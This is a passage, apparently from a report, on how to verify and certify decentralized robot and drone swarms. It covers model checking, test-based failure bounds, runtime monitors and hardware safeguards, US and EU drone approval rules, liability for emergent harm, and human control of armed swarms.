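A rescue team may not know beforehand how many drones it will launch, and checking a swarm of 20 does not show how a swarm of 21 will behave. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano tried to check swarms of every size at once. This problem is undecidable in general, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. Their program gives an answer in some cases and otherwise returns "FAIL".

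The program builds an abstract model that includes every run possible in a swarm of any size, and perhaps some runs that no real swarm could produce. Suppose the probability of a collision must be at most 1%. If the highest probability in the abstract model is within that limit, every larger swarm is also within it, and the program only has to check the smallest swarms directly. If the abstract model exceeds the limit, an impossible run might be the cause, so the result does not show whether real swarms are safe.

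In a foraging example, Lomuscio and Pirovano showed that the probability of delivering any food was at most 25% in fewer than four steps and at most 99% in fewer than 16, however many robots took part. Adding robots does not raise these limits because robots in this model search and carry food one at a time, so a step is one robot's action and not a fixed amount of time. A large swarm could get through 16 steps much faster than a small one. Because these figures are upper limits, they do not guarantee that the swarm will deliver anything.

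A second example shows how a group can become less reliable as it gains equally reliable members. Robots move along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a position sensor, which can be wrong by up to two units in either direction. A robot with a sensor stops when its reading reaches 20 and signals the robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, each sensor has a 20% chance of reading 20, but with seven such robots the chance of a false signal there is 79%, because any one of them can stop the others too early. In the abstract model, the highest probability that a robot without a sensor stops in the wrong place was 1. The model with seven sensor-equipped robots already had about 15.7 million states and took 16 minutes to build and check.

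Lomuscio and Pirovano's *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* adds faults to the foraging robots, which can drop their food while moving. The method allows at most one fault per time step, so it would not cover a jammed satellite signal that disables every drone at once.

### What a clean test record can show

Testing the real swarm avoids the simplifications of a model, but it covers only the runs that take place. Suppose a team tests a swarm N times without a failure. If the true chance of failure in each run is p, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

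(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N when N is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failures per run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the tests alone have not shown this. If each search takes 40 minutes, 30,000 runs would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years of continuous flying. A single failure would raise the number of runs needed for the same bound to about 47,000.

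Simulation can provide the numbers, but the bound then applies to failures in simulation and doesn't cover faults that the simulator leaves out. The runs also have to be independent. A team that runs 30,000 simulations using the same 100 wind recordings has tested the swarm in only 100 wind conditions.

The bound holds only for the tested conditions, including the number of drones, the software version and the kind of terrain. In Verdoucq and colleagues' simulations, going from ten drones to twenty moved the boundary between loose and orderly flight, so failure-free tests with ten would be weak evidence about how twenty would behave. After a software update, the team would also need to explain why the earlier test runs still apply.

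### Comparing models, simulations and robots

Each method has different weaknesses, so engineers can apply several to the same requirement and compare the results. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, call this a corroborative approach. They tested it on five robots that collected three carriers (small platforms for transporting coats) in a model cloakroom 3.7 metres square.

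The robots were never to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one was to be in the amber zone around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots were allowed to stand still for more than 10 seconds outside the delivery area. With only five robots, one is already 20% of the swarm, so in effect none could stand still that long.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed physics simulator and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built a counting model with six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and avoiding a collision during each of these. They filled this model with data from the simulations and used PRISM to check about 55 properties.

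All the methods showed robots breaking the fire-exit rule. In the model based on the simple simulator, the first violation came at time step 11, about 11 seconds into the trial. The methods gave different results for how much time the robots spent near the exit.

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
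| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

If the rule had allowed 60 seconds in the red zone, the swarm would have passed in simulation and failed in the physical tests. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute such differences to the robots' random movements and to small simulation errors that build up during a trial. They add that physical tests are too expensive to repeat often enough to show whether the difference would shrink. The physical figures are also approximate, because the cameras sometimes lost sight of robots under carriers, once for 22.8 seconds.

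The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it appears. Because the formal model used simulation data, it could not independently confirm that the simulation was right. The researchers also averaged the data over all the trials before checking it, which can hide the rare runs that matter most for safety. The violation was not very surprising, because the robots wandered at random and had no cues in their environment to show where the exit was.

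Confirming a failure is also much easier than confirming safety. One violation proves that the swarm can break the rule, but five clean trials would have left a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the failure rate. The researchers suggested using a radio beacon to keep the robots away from the exit, and planned to repeat the checks after such changes. The simple simulation also showed robots avoiding collisions more often than doing their work, which could lead to livelock, where robots keep moving but make no progress.

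### Building a safety argument with AERoS

Somebody still has to decide whether all this evidence is good enough. An assurance case sets out that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, proposed a process for building one for a swarm. They adapted it from guidance on machine learning because existing robot standards covered individual robots but not emergent behavior. The process has six stages, which engineers can repeat as they find problems:

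1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the task, the surroundings, what each robot can sense and the harm the group could cause. In the cloakroom, one such hazard is a blocked escape route.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn each hazard into a measurable limit. For example, robots must travel below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor. Separate limits cover normal operation, operation with faults and the worst case.
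3. **Data.** They decide which conditions the tests must include, how to measure the results and what information each robot may use. A cloakroom robot can receive data only from robots within 5 metres.
4. **Behavior design.** They write or evolve the local rule and test whether the group does its job.
5. **Verification.** They choose a method for each requirement. A probabilistic model suits a limit on how long robots stand still, while a faulty wheel is easier to study in simulation or with real hardware.
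6. **Deployment.** They install the rule on the robots, list the ways in which real behavior might differ from the tests, and test again in realistic conditions with a way to shut down the whole swarm.

At every stage, the engineers add their results to a diagram that links each safety claim to its evidence. A reviewer can then see, for example, which tests and assumptions support the claim that robots will not block an exit.

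The process leaves the most important choices to engineers: whether they have found every hazard, which limits are acceptable and how much testing is enough. One sample requirement is to repeat simulations "a sufficient number of times", but it doesn't specify the number. A safety expert reviewed the sample requirements, and the researchers checked all but one of them in simulation. Another expert might still have chosen different limits.

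Even a requirement with a precise number may be impossible to verify. One sample requirement allows fewer than one high-impact collision in a day of normal operation. Another says that such collisions must rise by less than 0.1% when 10% of the robots lose communication. Engineers would need to observe millions of collisions to measure a 0.1% increase, but the first requirement allows fewer than one a day. A limit on the total number of collisions during a communication failure would be easier to test.

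Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not given a worked example of the whole process. The process is a reasonable guide to what an assurance case should contain, but there is little evidence yet that following it produces safer swarms.

### Keeping robots apart during operation

A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a robot during operation and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. It can be much simpler than the local rule it supervises, so engineers may be able to verify the monitor even when they cannot predict everything the rule will do.

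One way to keep two robots apart is a control barrier, which limits how fast they may approach each other. Let d be the distance between them, D the smallest distance allowed, and h = d − D the remaining margin. The control-barrier condition is:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

This means the closing speed may be at most γ times the margin, where γ is a number the designer chooses. Suppose D is 5 metres and γ is 0.5 per second. Two drones flying head-on at 4 metres per second each have a closing speed of 8 metres per second. The condition allows this until they are 21 metres apart. At 13 metres the limit is 4 metres per second, at 7 metres it is 1, and at 5 metres it is zero. The drones can therefore approach a separation of 5 metres but never get closer than that.

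The monitor checks each command from the local rule before the drone carries it out. If the command respects the limit for every neighbor, the monitor leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor replaces it with the closest command that respects the limit for every neighbor.

The guarantee holds only if the drones can do what the condition requires. In this example, each drone has to brake at 2 metres per second squared when the two are 21 metres apart. The drones that collided at the start of the section could brake that hard, but they detected each other only at 6 metres, which was too late. Position errors also reduce the margin. If each drone's position can be wrong by 3 metres, the drones may be 6 metres closer than they appear, so D has to rise from 5 metres to 11. The calculation also assumes that both drones brake when required. If one drone's monitor fails, the other may have to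 move out of the way, because stopping would leave it in the first drone's path.

### Putting the last safeguard outside software

A software monitor on the robot's main computer can fail in the same attack as the program it checks. The Guarded Swarms architecture, first presented in 2025, therefore puts the final safeguard in analog circuits on each vehicle. These circuits would measure quantities such as tilt and distance to obstacles, and any one of them could block or limit a command just before it reached the motors.

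Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, ran the first working version, but only in simulation. Two drones and a ground vehicle guarded a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. A program selected the nearest drone to intercept it. Because this program acted as a central dispatcher, the results are more relevant to runtime monitors than to decentralized control. A separate program stood in for the analog circuits and commanded the drones to stop when an obstacle was closer than 10 metres.

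The researchers compared two ways of enforcing that order. The first relied on the drone's own control software to obey it. In the second, an independent gate between that software and the autopilot let only approved commands through. They then attacked the system, running each case ten times.

| Attack | Control software enforces the stop | Independent gate enforces the stop |
|---|---|---|
| False mission toward a building | No collisions | No collisions |
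| Compromised control software | 10 collisions | No collisions |

With compromised software, the drone hit the building at 4.94 metres per second in every run, but with the gate it stopped about 5.9 metres away. Both cases used the same safety program and limits, so the difference came from where the researchers put the power to block a command.

Ten clean runs are still very few. Borghoff and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0 to 27.8% for the collision rate. Their upper limit differs from the 26% bound because they use a slightly different formula. More importantly, the gate and the safety program ran on the same computer as everything else. The simulation therefore supports the design's logic but did not test the central claim that separate circuits would keep working if an attacker took over the whole computer.

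The tests also showed that the safeguard can fail if its clock is wrong. When the researchers held the clock at zero, the safeguard treated all its sensor data as out of date and blocked every command, which grounded a healthy vehicle. When they froze the clock at a plausible later time, it kept relying on old readings from sensors that had stopped sending data. The researchers recommend a clock that attackers cannot change, and note that the analog circuits would not need one.

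In an early version, two drones collided while the safeguard was active. The dispatcher kept reassigning the interception to whichever drone was nearest, so both flew to the same place. Each drone's distance sensor measured only along a single line straight ahead, but the drones approached each other from above, below and the side. The researchers fixed the dispatcher so that it assigned each target only once, and concluded that the hardware version would need to sense in every direction.

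### Why avoiding collisions is not enough

Even a perfect collision monitor cannot ensure a safe mission. Two drones that meet head-on in a gully could hover just over 5 metres apart until their batteries run low, satisfying the control-barrier condition the whole time. The cloakroom robots could block a fire exit without touching anyone or anything.

Guarded Swarms has the same limitation. When Borghoff and colleagues fed the system false sensor reports of an intruder, it accepted them as a confirmed threat in all ten runs. It launched a mission against the nonexistent target whenever the supervisor, a script standing in for a person, approved. The safeguard did not intervene because flying toward empty sky breaks no limit on distance or tilt. In another test, the supervisor approved a response to a real intruder 20 seconds after the first confirmation. By then the evidence had expired,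 so in all 20 runs the system released no mission and the intruder got through, although nothing collided.

A monitor on one drone can measure that drone's distance from its neighbors, but it cannot check whether the group has searched the whole moor. That requires information from many drones, which may arrive late or be wrong. If a drone with a fogged lens marks the gully where a missing walker is lying as searched, the swarm can miss him even though every monitor is working correctly.

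## Civil certification and operating approval

Aviation authorities assess whether a drone operation could injure people on the ground or endanger other aircraft. In a search for a missing walker, they leave it to the rescue team to judge whether the drones are effective. The authorities assess safety by examining the aircraft, the pilot, the organization and the planned operation, but some of a swarm's behavior is not a property of any of these.

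### What authorities examine

The eCFR's *Part 107* (2016) contains the US rules for most civil drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies mainly on the pilot and on operating limits. The pilot must be at least 16 and show aeronautical knowledge, usually by passing a test. The pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight, and it must generally fly no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres). The FAA does not certify the design of most of these drones, so the pilot must check before each flight that the aircraft is safe to fly. Operators who want to exceed the standard limits must provide more information about their organization, such as how it trains people and handles emergencies.

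| What the authority examines | Typical evidence | What this can miss in a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Weight, condition, performance after a failure | How the aircraft reacts to other drones |
| Pilot | Knowledge test, training | Whether a person can predict the group |
| Organization | Manuals, records, maintenance | Who controls the software when drones from several owners fly together |
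| Operation | Height, area, airspace, weather | What the drones do to one another inside those limits |

The clearest gap is in assessing coordination software, which runs on every drone but has effects that appear only when the drones interact. An inspector who examines one aircraft can't observe those effects. Another gap arises when the group's membership changes, because an approval for 20 drones may not be good evidence about the 13 still flying after a battery change, or about a group that three drones from a neighboring team have joined.

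An update to one type of robot can also change how the whole swarm behaves. Suppose the rescue team flies ten drones from each of two manufacturers, and one manufacturer saves battery power by cutting its drones' broadcasts from five a second to one. The updated drones pass all their own tests. The other ten are unchanged, but they treat a neighbor as lost after half a second of silence and move into the gap, so they now fly dangerously toward drones that are still there.

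Testing every combination is not practical. Three types of drone, each with four software versions, make 12 variants, and a swarm of twenty could contain about 85 million mixes of them. An authority could require every drone to run the same version, which is simple but rules out mixed fleets, or it could require a new safety assessment whenever any version changes.

### The one-aircraft limit in the United States

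Section 107.35 of the US rules forbids anyone to act as pilot or visual observer for more than one drone at a time. According to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, automation does not lift this limit, although a company may fly several drones if each has its own pilot. The guide calls one person operating several drones a "swarm type of operation", and Tempest Droneworx, in a contractor's report to the FAA, describes swarms as a common way to fly several drones, but neither use of the word implies decentralized control.

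An operator can apply for a waiver, permission to depart from a particular rule under stated conditions. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Public Service Electric & Gas, a New Jersey utility, lets one pilot operate more than one drone at once, beyond the pilot's sight. St Joseph's Health in Paterson received a *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) in nearly the same terms. Each waiver covers only the operations it describes, so neither is a general finding that the drones are safe in groups.

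A waiver of the one-aircraft limit leaves section 107.19 in force, and that section matters more for decentralized control. It makes the pilot directly responsible for the operation and requires that they be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. It is not on part 107's list of rules that the FAA can waive. A search leader whose drones regularly fly behind a ridge, out of contact, would have trouble showing that they could direct each one. The pilot must also ensure that a drone poses no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason. A drone that lands by itself when its permission to fly expires would help meet that duty.

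Congress has since broadened the FAA's power to grant waivers, which under section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 can cover any regulation (Mondaq, 2026). An operation can qualify if it has little effect on the public, offers high value in infrequent use (such as search and rescue), involves something unprecedented, or would be safer with a waiver. A decentralized swarm could qualify as unprecedented. The applicant still has to show that the operation would not reduce safety or would be as safe as the rule requires. The supporting documents include emergency procedures, a training program, flight history and a safety risk analysis.

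Flight history would be difficult to use as evidence for a swarm, because a clean record applies only to the conditions in which the drones flew. The team would have to report flights by group size and software version, including those in which drones split up or jammed.

### One pilot and four drones

In July 2025, the FAA's expedited waiver for police and fire services assumed one pilot for one drone (*Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization*, 2025). Agencies could ask for an exception to fly multiple drones, but the FAA would consider each request separately. Volunteer search-and-rescue organizations usually could not get the waiver and had to apply for a near equivalent under part 107.

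The Las Vegas police received approval for one pilot to oversee up to four drones in September 2025, according to Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues* (2026). (BVLOS means flight beyond the pilot's visual line of sight.) Skydio makes the drones and published this account as sponsored content. Its summary of the waiver, *Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department*, gives these limits:

- The drones may fly up to 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground, or higher within 50 feet of a structure.
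- They may fly no more than 3 miles (4.8 kilometres) away.
- They may fly over people only if they carry a parachute.
- Visibility may be as low as half a mile, compared with the usual minimum of 3 miles, but the drones must stay clear of clouds.

The New York Power Authority followed with an FAA waiver in early 2026. *NYPA Receives FAA Waiver Allowing Expanded Drone Operations* (2026) describes one pilot monitoring up to four drones at once. In March the FAA introduced a faster process for public safety agencies, and Skydio lists 12 more police and sheriff's departments that received multi-drone approval. The FAA's own list of 2026 waivers includes several of these departments, such as San Francisco and Jefferson Parish, but not the number of drones each pilot may fly. DroneXL (2026) noted that the announcement did not include the conditions of each waiver, so outsiders had little basis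 for judging what evidence had persuaded the FAA.

Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the FAA analyzes each system and typically allows about four drones per pilot, though this is not a legal ceiling. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* describes a security company, Sunflower Labs, whose pilots may fly six at once. Because each drone flies for no more than eight hours a day, the company expects each pilot to support at least 18 installed systems, with no more than six drones in the air at a time.

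The Las Vegas fleet is under central supervision. According to Skydio, the pilot sends each drone to a call or starts a preprogrammed mission, sees its position and video on one screen, and can take manual control of any drone. The pilot can also pause all the drones, make them descend or bring them home with one click. The drones handle their own routes and emergencies, but none chooses its next task based on what its neighbors are doing. If one crashes, the others continue the tasks they already have, and the pilot decides whether to send a replacement.

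For such a fleet, the FAA's main question was whether one pilot could supervise several aircraft without reducing safety. An authority can answer this question about workload and fan-out by examining the screen, the automation and the pilot's tasks. A decentralized swarm also raises the question of how the aircraft affect one another, which four drones flying separate inspections barely test. The approvals are a step toward larger fleets, but they offer almost no precedent for approving emergent behavior.

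### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules that would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight without individual waivers. Smaller or lower-risk operators would need a permit, while larger or higher-risk ones would need a certificate and face closer oversight (Autonomy Global, 2025). Operators would also have to run their own training programs, keep detailed records and adopt cybersecurity policies (DLA Piper, 2025). This would shift attention from the individual pilot to the organization, which would have to manage a swarm's software versions and group tests.

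The proposal omits part 107's limit of one aircraft per person. It assumes highly automated aircraft that people direct through simple commands rather than fly by hand. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, while flight coordinators would oversee flights and intervene where necessary. The number of aircraft one coordinator could handle would depend on the aircraft's design and the operator's procedures.

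Permits would also limit an organization's fleet to 100 active aircraft for package delivery and 25 for several other uses, including some civic work. These limits don't establish that one person can supervise that many aircraft or that the aircraft can safely coordinate among themselves.

Under the proposal, automated services would check planned flights against each other before takeoff. A delivery company could submit a route for each drone, but drones following local rules have no routes to submit. A rescue team would probably have to reserve the airspace over the whole moor as one block. The service could then keep other traffic out, but the swarm's drones would have to avoid each other.

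An executive order had set a deadline that DLA Piper calculated as 2 April 2026, but the FAA did not send the final Part 108 rule for White House review until 10 July. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its contents were not yet public. According to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline. The proposed provisions on supervision and fleet size could therefore still change, and at that point an operator who wanted one pilot for several drones still needed a waiver.

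### Europe's risk assessment

In the European Union, flights that exceed the basic drone rules but don't need full aircraft certification fall into the "specific" category. Their operators usually prepare a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. It works in steps:

1. The operator finds the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures such as a parachute can lower it.
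2. The operator finds the air risk class, which reflects how likely the drone is to meet crewed aircraft.
3. Together, the two classes give an assurance level from I to VI.
4. The level determines how strong the evidence must be for a list of safety objectives, including crew training, maintenance and a suitable control interface.
5. The operator also has to show that the drone will not escape into neighboring areas where it could do more harm.

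A small drone over a nearly empty moor, in low airspace with little traffic, would typically be assigned level II. The ground risk table has no column for the number of aircraft, so each of twenty drones would get the same class as one flying alone. That is reasonable for the risk per flight hour, but an hour of searching with twenty drones is twenty flight hours. If the drones crash independently, the search leader should expect twenty times as many crashes in an afternoon as with one drone.

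An average per flight hour also hides common-cause failures. Twenty emergencies in the same second, after someone jams the satellite signal, are far harder for a pilot to handle than twenty spread over several months, even if the average is the same.

An operator who wants one pilot to fly several drones has to justify this mainly through the safety objectives on training, procedures and the interface. Those objectives suit a supervised fleet fairly well. For a swarm, the operator and the authority would also have to agree on evidence about interactions, such as the largest group tested, the effect of lost messages and what happens when the network splits. Europe's simplified standard scenarios don't cover these operations, because they allow a pilot to operate only one aircraft at a time.

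### Machinery and AI rules for ground robots

Ground robots have no equivalent of an aviation authority that approves each operation. In the EU, their manufacturers must comply with product safety law, which from 20 January 2027 includes the new Machinery Regulation. Where relevant, under this regulation, a mobile machine that drives itself must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement, and the machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

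This requirement is hard to reconcile with a swarm that reports only through its nearest members. A robot that has lost contact with its supervisor may be one that decentralized control is meant to keep working. A manufacturer could argue that the requirement is not relevant to a particular machine, but the safer design would be to stop any robot that stays out of contact for too long. The swarm could still coordinate without a dispatcher, but it would tolerate broken links less well.

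The regulation also treats several machines as one if somebody arranges and controls them so that they function as a whole. A warehouse swarm sold as a set could fit this description, and its manufacturer would then have to assess group hazards such as blocked exits. It is much less clear who would have that duty if robots from different owners met and began to coordinate. Someone who changes a machine after sale takes on the manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer did not plan for the change and it creates a new or greater risk that requires further protective measures. This rule can apply to software, so it covers part of the update problem, but it does not cover the earlier example, where the risk appeared in machines that nobody had modified.

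Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains a more general duty of human oversight. People assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it and stop it safely. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, assume that robot swarms will fall under the Act and that some will count as high-risk.

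That assumption probably holds for some swarms and fails for others. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only follow rules people wrote. It would usually cover a swarm controlled by a trained neural network, but might not cover one controlled by three handwritten flocking weights. The second swarm's group behavior can be just as hard to predict, so the legal duty depends more on how engineers made the rule than on how well a person can oversee the result.

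Article 14 applies to a covered swarm only if the swarm is also classified as high-risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a swarm could be classified this way if its AI served as a safety component in machinery that needed an independent assessment. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 would therefore not apply before August 2028 to a ground robot classified as high-risk through machinery law, and would apply then only if the amended Act still classifies the robot that way. Article 14 does not apply directly to drones that fall under EU aircraft certification.

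### Proposals for autonomous and adaptive systems

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021) suggest dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers, so that regulators can ask for different evidence about each:

- **Reactions** are low-level responses, such as holding altitude in a gust. Engineers can analyze and test these much as they do an ordinary autopilot.
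- **Rules** cover known situations, such as giving way to a helicopter. Formal verification can show whether the system follows them.
- **Principles** guide the system when rules conflict or don't cover the case, as when an injured person is lying inside a no-fly area.

The division into layers is useful because it stops one difficult ethical decision from making the whole aircraft seem impossible to certify. It fits a swarm less well, because all twenty drones could react correctly and follow every rule and still jam at the mouth of a gully. An assessor would have to apply the layers again to the group, using the kind of evidence that AERoS organizes into a safety argument.

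Another proposal, which Rushby called runtime certification in 2008, is to leave part of certification until the system is operating. The authority approves a set of assumptions and a runtime monitor that checks during the mission whether those assumptions still hold. This suits adaptive systems because engineers do not have to foresee every situation, only to recognize when the robot has left the conditions they assessed.

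Schneider and Trapp developed a version for systems whose members change, in *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (2013). Each unit carries a machine-readable certificate listing what the unit guarantees and what it needs from others. For example, a rescue drone might guarantee a separation of 5 metres as long as its neighbors broadcast their positions five times a second. If two drones fly towards each other, each at 4 metres per second, they get 1.6 metres closer between broadcasts. If an updated drone broadcasts only once a second, they can get 8 metres closer. The first drone would detect that its condition was not met and either switch to a second guarantee, with a separation at least 6.4 metres larger, or keep the updated drone out of the group.

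Conditional certificates work well for robots joining, leaving and updating when a hazard involves only two robots. They help less with hazards that depend on the whole swarm. For example, any two drones could be compatible while forty of them overcrowd a landing field. The method also requires that engineers have identified the right conditions and that every certificate is accurate, since a drone that misreports its broadcast rate may pass the check.

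### Governing a swarm throughout its life

In a January 2025 paper in a Royal Society journal, Winfield and colleagues approach the problem through responsible robotics rather than certification. They argue that existing frameworks for responsible robotics are insufficient because engineers normally treat an emergent property as a fault to remove, whereas a swarm needs it to work. Building on questions by Hunt and Hauert, they separate the risks of individual robots from those of the swarm. For example, an assessor would ask whether one robot could be hacked, and then whether an attacker could subvert the group's behavior.

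Their framework begins with a consultation, in which the developers present the idea to a group that might include community representatives, local officials and regulators. This group can reject the idea before anyone designs the swarm. If the project continues, the engineers write down the requirements. Members of both groups then carry out an ethical risk assessment of those requirements, covering possible physical, social and environmental harm. Once the design is complete, the team tests individual robots, the whole swarm and the operator's interface, then reviews the risks again. Operators receive training in the values behind the design as well as in the equipment.

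Once the swarm is running, it records each robot's activity, the group's arrangement and every human intervention. A governance board chaired by an independent expert can require changes. The board supervises the swarm closely during a probationary period and more lightly once unexpected behavior is rare enough. A serious accident leads to the recovery of the whole swarm, an independent investigation and a return to probation.

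The probationary period is the most practical part for a swarm, because tests before launch will miss some group behavior and someone needs the authority to act on what appears later. Near misses would count too. Part 107, by contrast, requires accident reports only for serious injuries and for property damage above $500, excluding the drone itself, so a pilot would not have to report that a swarm had split in two and narrowly avoided a helicopter.

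Four invented cases show how the assessment works. In one, 30 large drones patrol California for three months to detect and fight forest fires. The proposed safeguards include a safe fallback such as circling, recorded data, and human approval before the swarm fights a fire, which might be a controlled burn or a barbecue. In another, delivery robots that are harmless individually could gather outside a hospital and block the entrance, a hazard that inspecting one robot would never reveal.

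The framework is a governance proposal, and following it would not give an operator a legal certificate. The risk ratings are judgments, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that such an assessment is subjective and may miss risks. They do not set a threshold for ending probation or explain what legal power would let the board overrule an unwilling owner. They also describe robustness as coming "for free" with swarms, which is too optimistic given the anchoring effect that Winfield helped to measure. An authority should ask for evidence of robustness, as it would for any other safety claim.

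### Whether local guarantees are enough

Vásárhelyi considers decentralized swarms harder to certify, which is true for requirements that depend on the whole group. No drone can check by itself that the network will stay connected or that the group will never jam. A central plan is easier to assess, although the assessor still has to consider what happens when the planner fails.

Many aviation hazards can be controlled without predicting what the swarm will do. A drone can enforce its own height limit, stay inside a boundary, keep its distance from neighbors and land when its permission expires. If engineers can verify those safeguards, an authority can accept considerable uncertainty about the search pattern. For example, if a drone's boundary check fails but the rest of the drone still works, the drone will land when its permission expires. At 4 metres per second, with permissions that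 last 30 seconds, it can travel 120 metres after the operator stops issuing them before it begins to land. Adding 80 metres for the landing gives a safety margin of 200 metres, however many drones are flying.

An authority can state the guarantee's limits in advance. The margin assumes that the timer still works and that landing is safe there. If each drone's safeguards fail independently once in 100,000 flight hours, twenty drones will have such a failure about once in 5,000 hours of searching. A shared software bug could make the safeguards on all twenty fail at once.

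Bounded local guarantees should therefore be enough for some operations, especially over empty ground in closed airspace, where the worst likely outcome is damaged drones. They give much weaker assurance where the group's arrangement is itself dangerous, as in a crowded street or beside an emergency exit. An authority could start with the contained cases and widen the approval as evidence about the group accumulates. Like aviation approval of an ordinary helicopter search, this approval would not certify that the search will find the walker.

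### Who answers for emergent harm

Suppose two drones keep giving way to each other, drift beyond the edge of the moor and collide above a road. Falling parts injure a driver. The logs show that both drones followed their programs and had no broken components, so neither drone alone can usefully be called the cause of the accident.

Under the US rules, the pilot in command is the first person to answer to the authority, because section 107.19 makes that person directly responsible for the operation. This avoids a gap in formal responsibility, but the pilot may be blamed for a collision they had no realistic chance to prevent. In a civil claim, however, the driver could argue that the rescue team was negligent in launching so close to a road, or that the manufacturer sold a defective coordination system. Harm that emerges from the drones' interactions can still be foreseeable, particularly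 if earlier simulations had shown drones drifting in this way.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes some of these claims easier. It treats software as a product and does not require the injured person to prove negligence. In judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, so a manufacturer must also assess how a drone behaves when connected to others. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the injury once the claimant shows that it is likely. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can generally recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide the cost.

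The directive still requires a defective product and a company responsible for it. If a rescue team combined two safe products in an unsuitable way, the team might be the right defendant instead, under ordinary negligence law. Responsibility is hardest to assign when robots belong to many people. Winfield and colleagues discuss delivery robots that are owned by separate neighborhoods and pass parcels to each other, and warn that it may be unclear who commands them. They recommend marking each robot with its owner and a contact. This would help an injured person find one of the owners, but if five neighborhoods' robots together blocked an ambulance, the markings would not show how to divide the blame.

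The owners could settle part of this beforehand by naming one organization to accept responsibility for the combined operation, approve software versions and carry insurance for the group. The organization could refuse robots that did not meet its conditions, and the injured driver could sue it. Control would remain decentralized because the organization would not choose any robot's next action.

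Accident investigators also need evidence about the swarm as a group, because logs of each drone's own actions may show that every drone decided correctly without revealing the cause. They would need to know which messages each drone received, which software version it was running and which neighbors it counted as members of the swarm, all recorded with synchronized clocks. Winfield and colleagues found no previous work on accident investigation specifically for robot swarms. Until investigators have methods for this, the person legally responsible for a swarm may be unable to explain what it did.

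## Human control of armed swarms

Unlike a civil swarm, which harms people only by accident, an armed swarm is meant to kill or destroy, so armed forces have to judge beforehand what it will strike and who will be nearby. International humanitarian law (the law on how parties may fight a war) requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Those judgments depend on when an attack happens, and drones that coordinate by local rules can change the timing after a person has approved the plan.

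Decentralized control does not by itself make a swarm an autonomous weapon. The US Defense Department adopted a definition in 2012, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, under which an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets after activation with no further action by an operator. A swarm without a central controller could still wait for a person's approval before every strike, while a single missile that picks its own target would meet the definition.

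### Four decisions

In an armed mission, a person can keep or delegate each of four decisions:

| Decision | If a person keeps it | If the drones take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Area and duration | The person draws the boundary and sets the end time | The drones can extend the search or follow a target elsewhere |
| Target | The person picks a particular vehicle or building | The drones look for anything that matches a stored description |
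| Permission to strike | The person approves each attack shortly before it happens | The drones attack as soon as their programmed conditions hold |
| Abort | The person can call off an attack that is under way | Each drone judges whether something has changed |

A commander can choose the target but leave the timing of the strike to the drones. The power to abort is of little use if the commander gets no warning before an attack.

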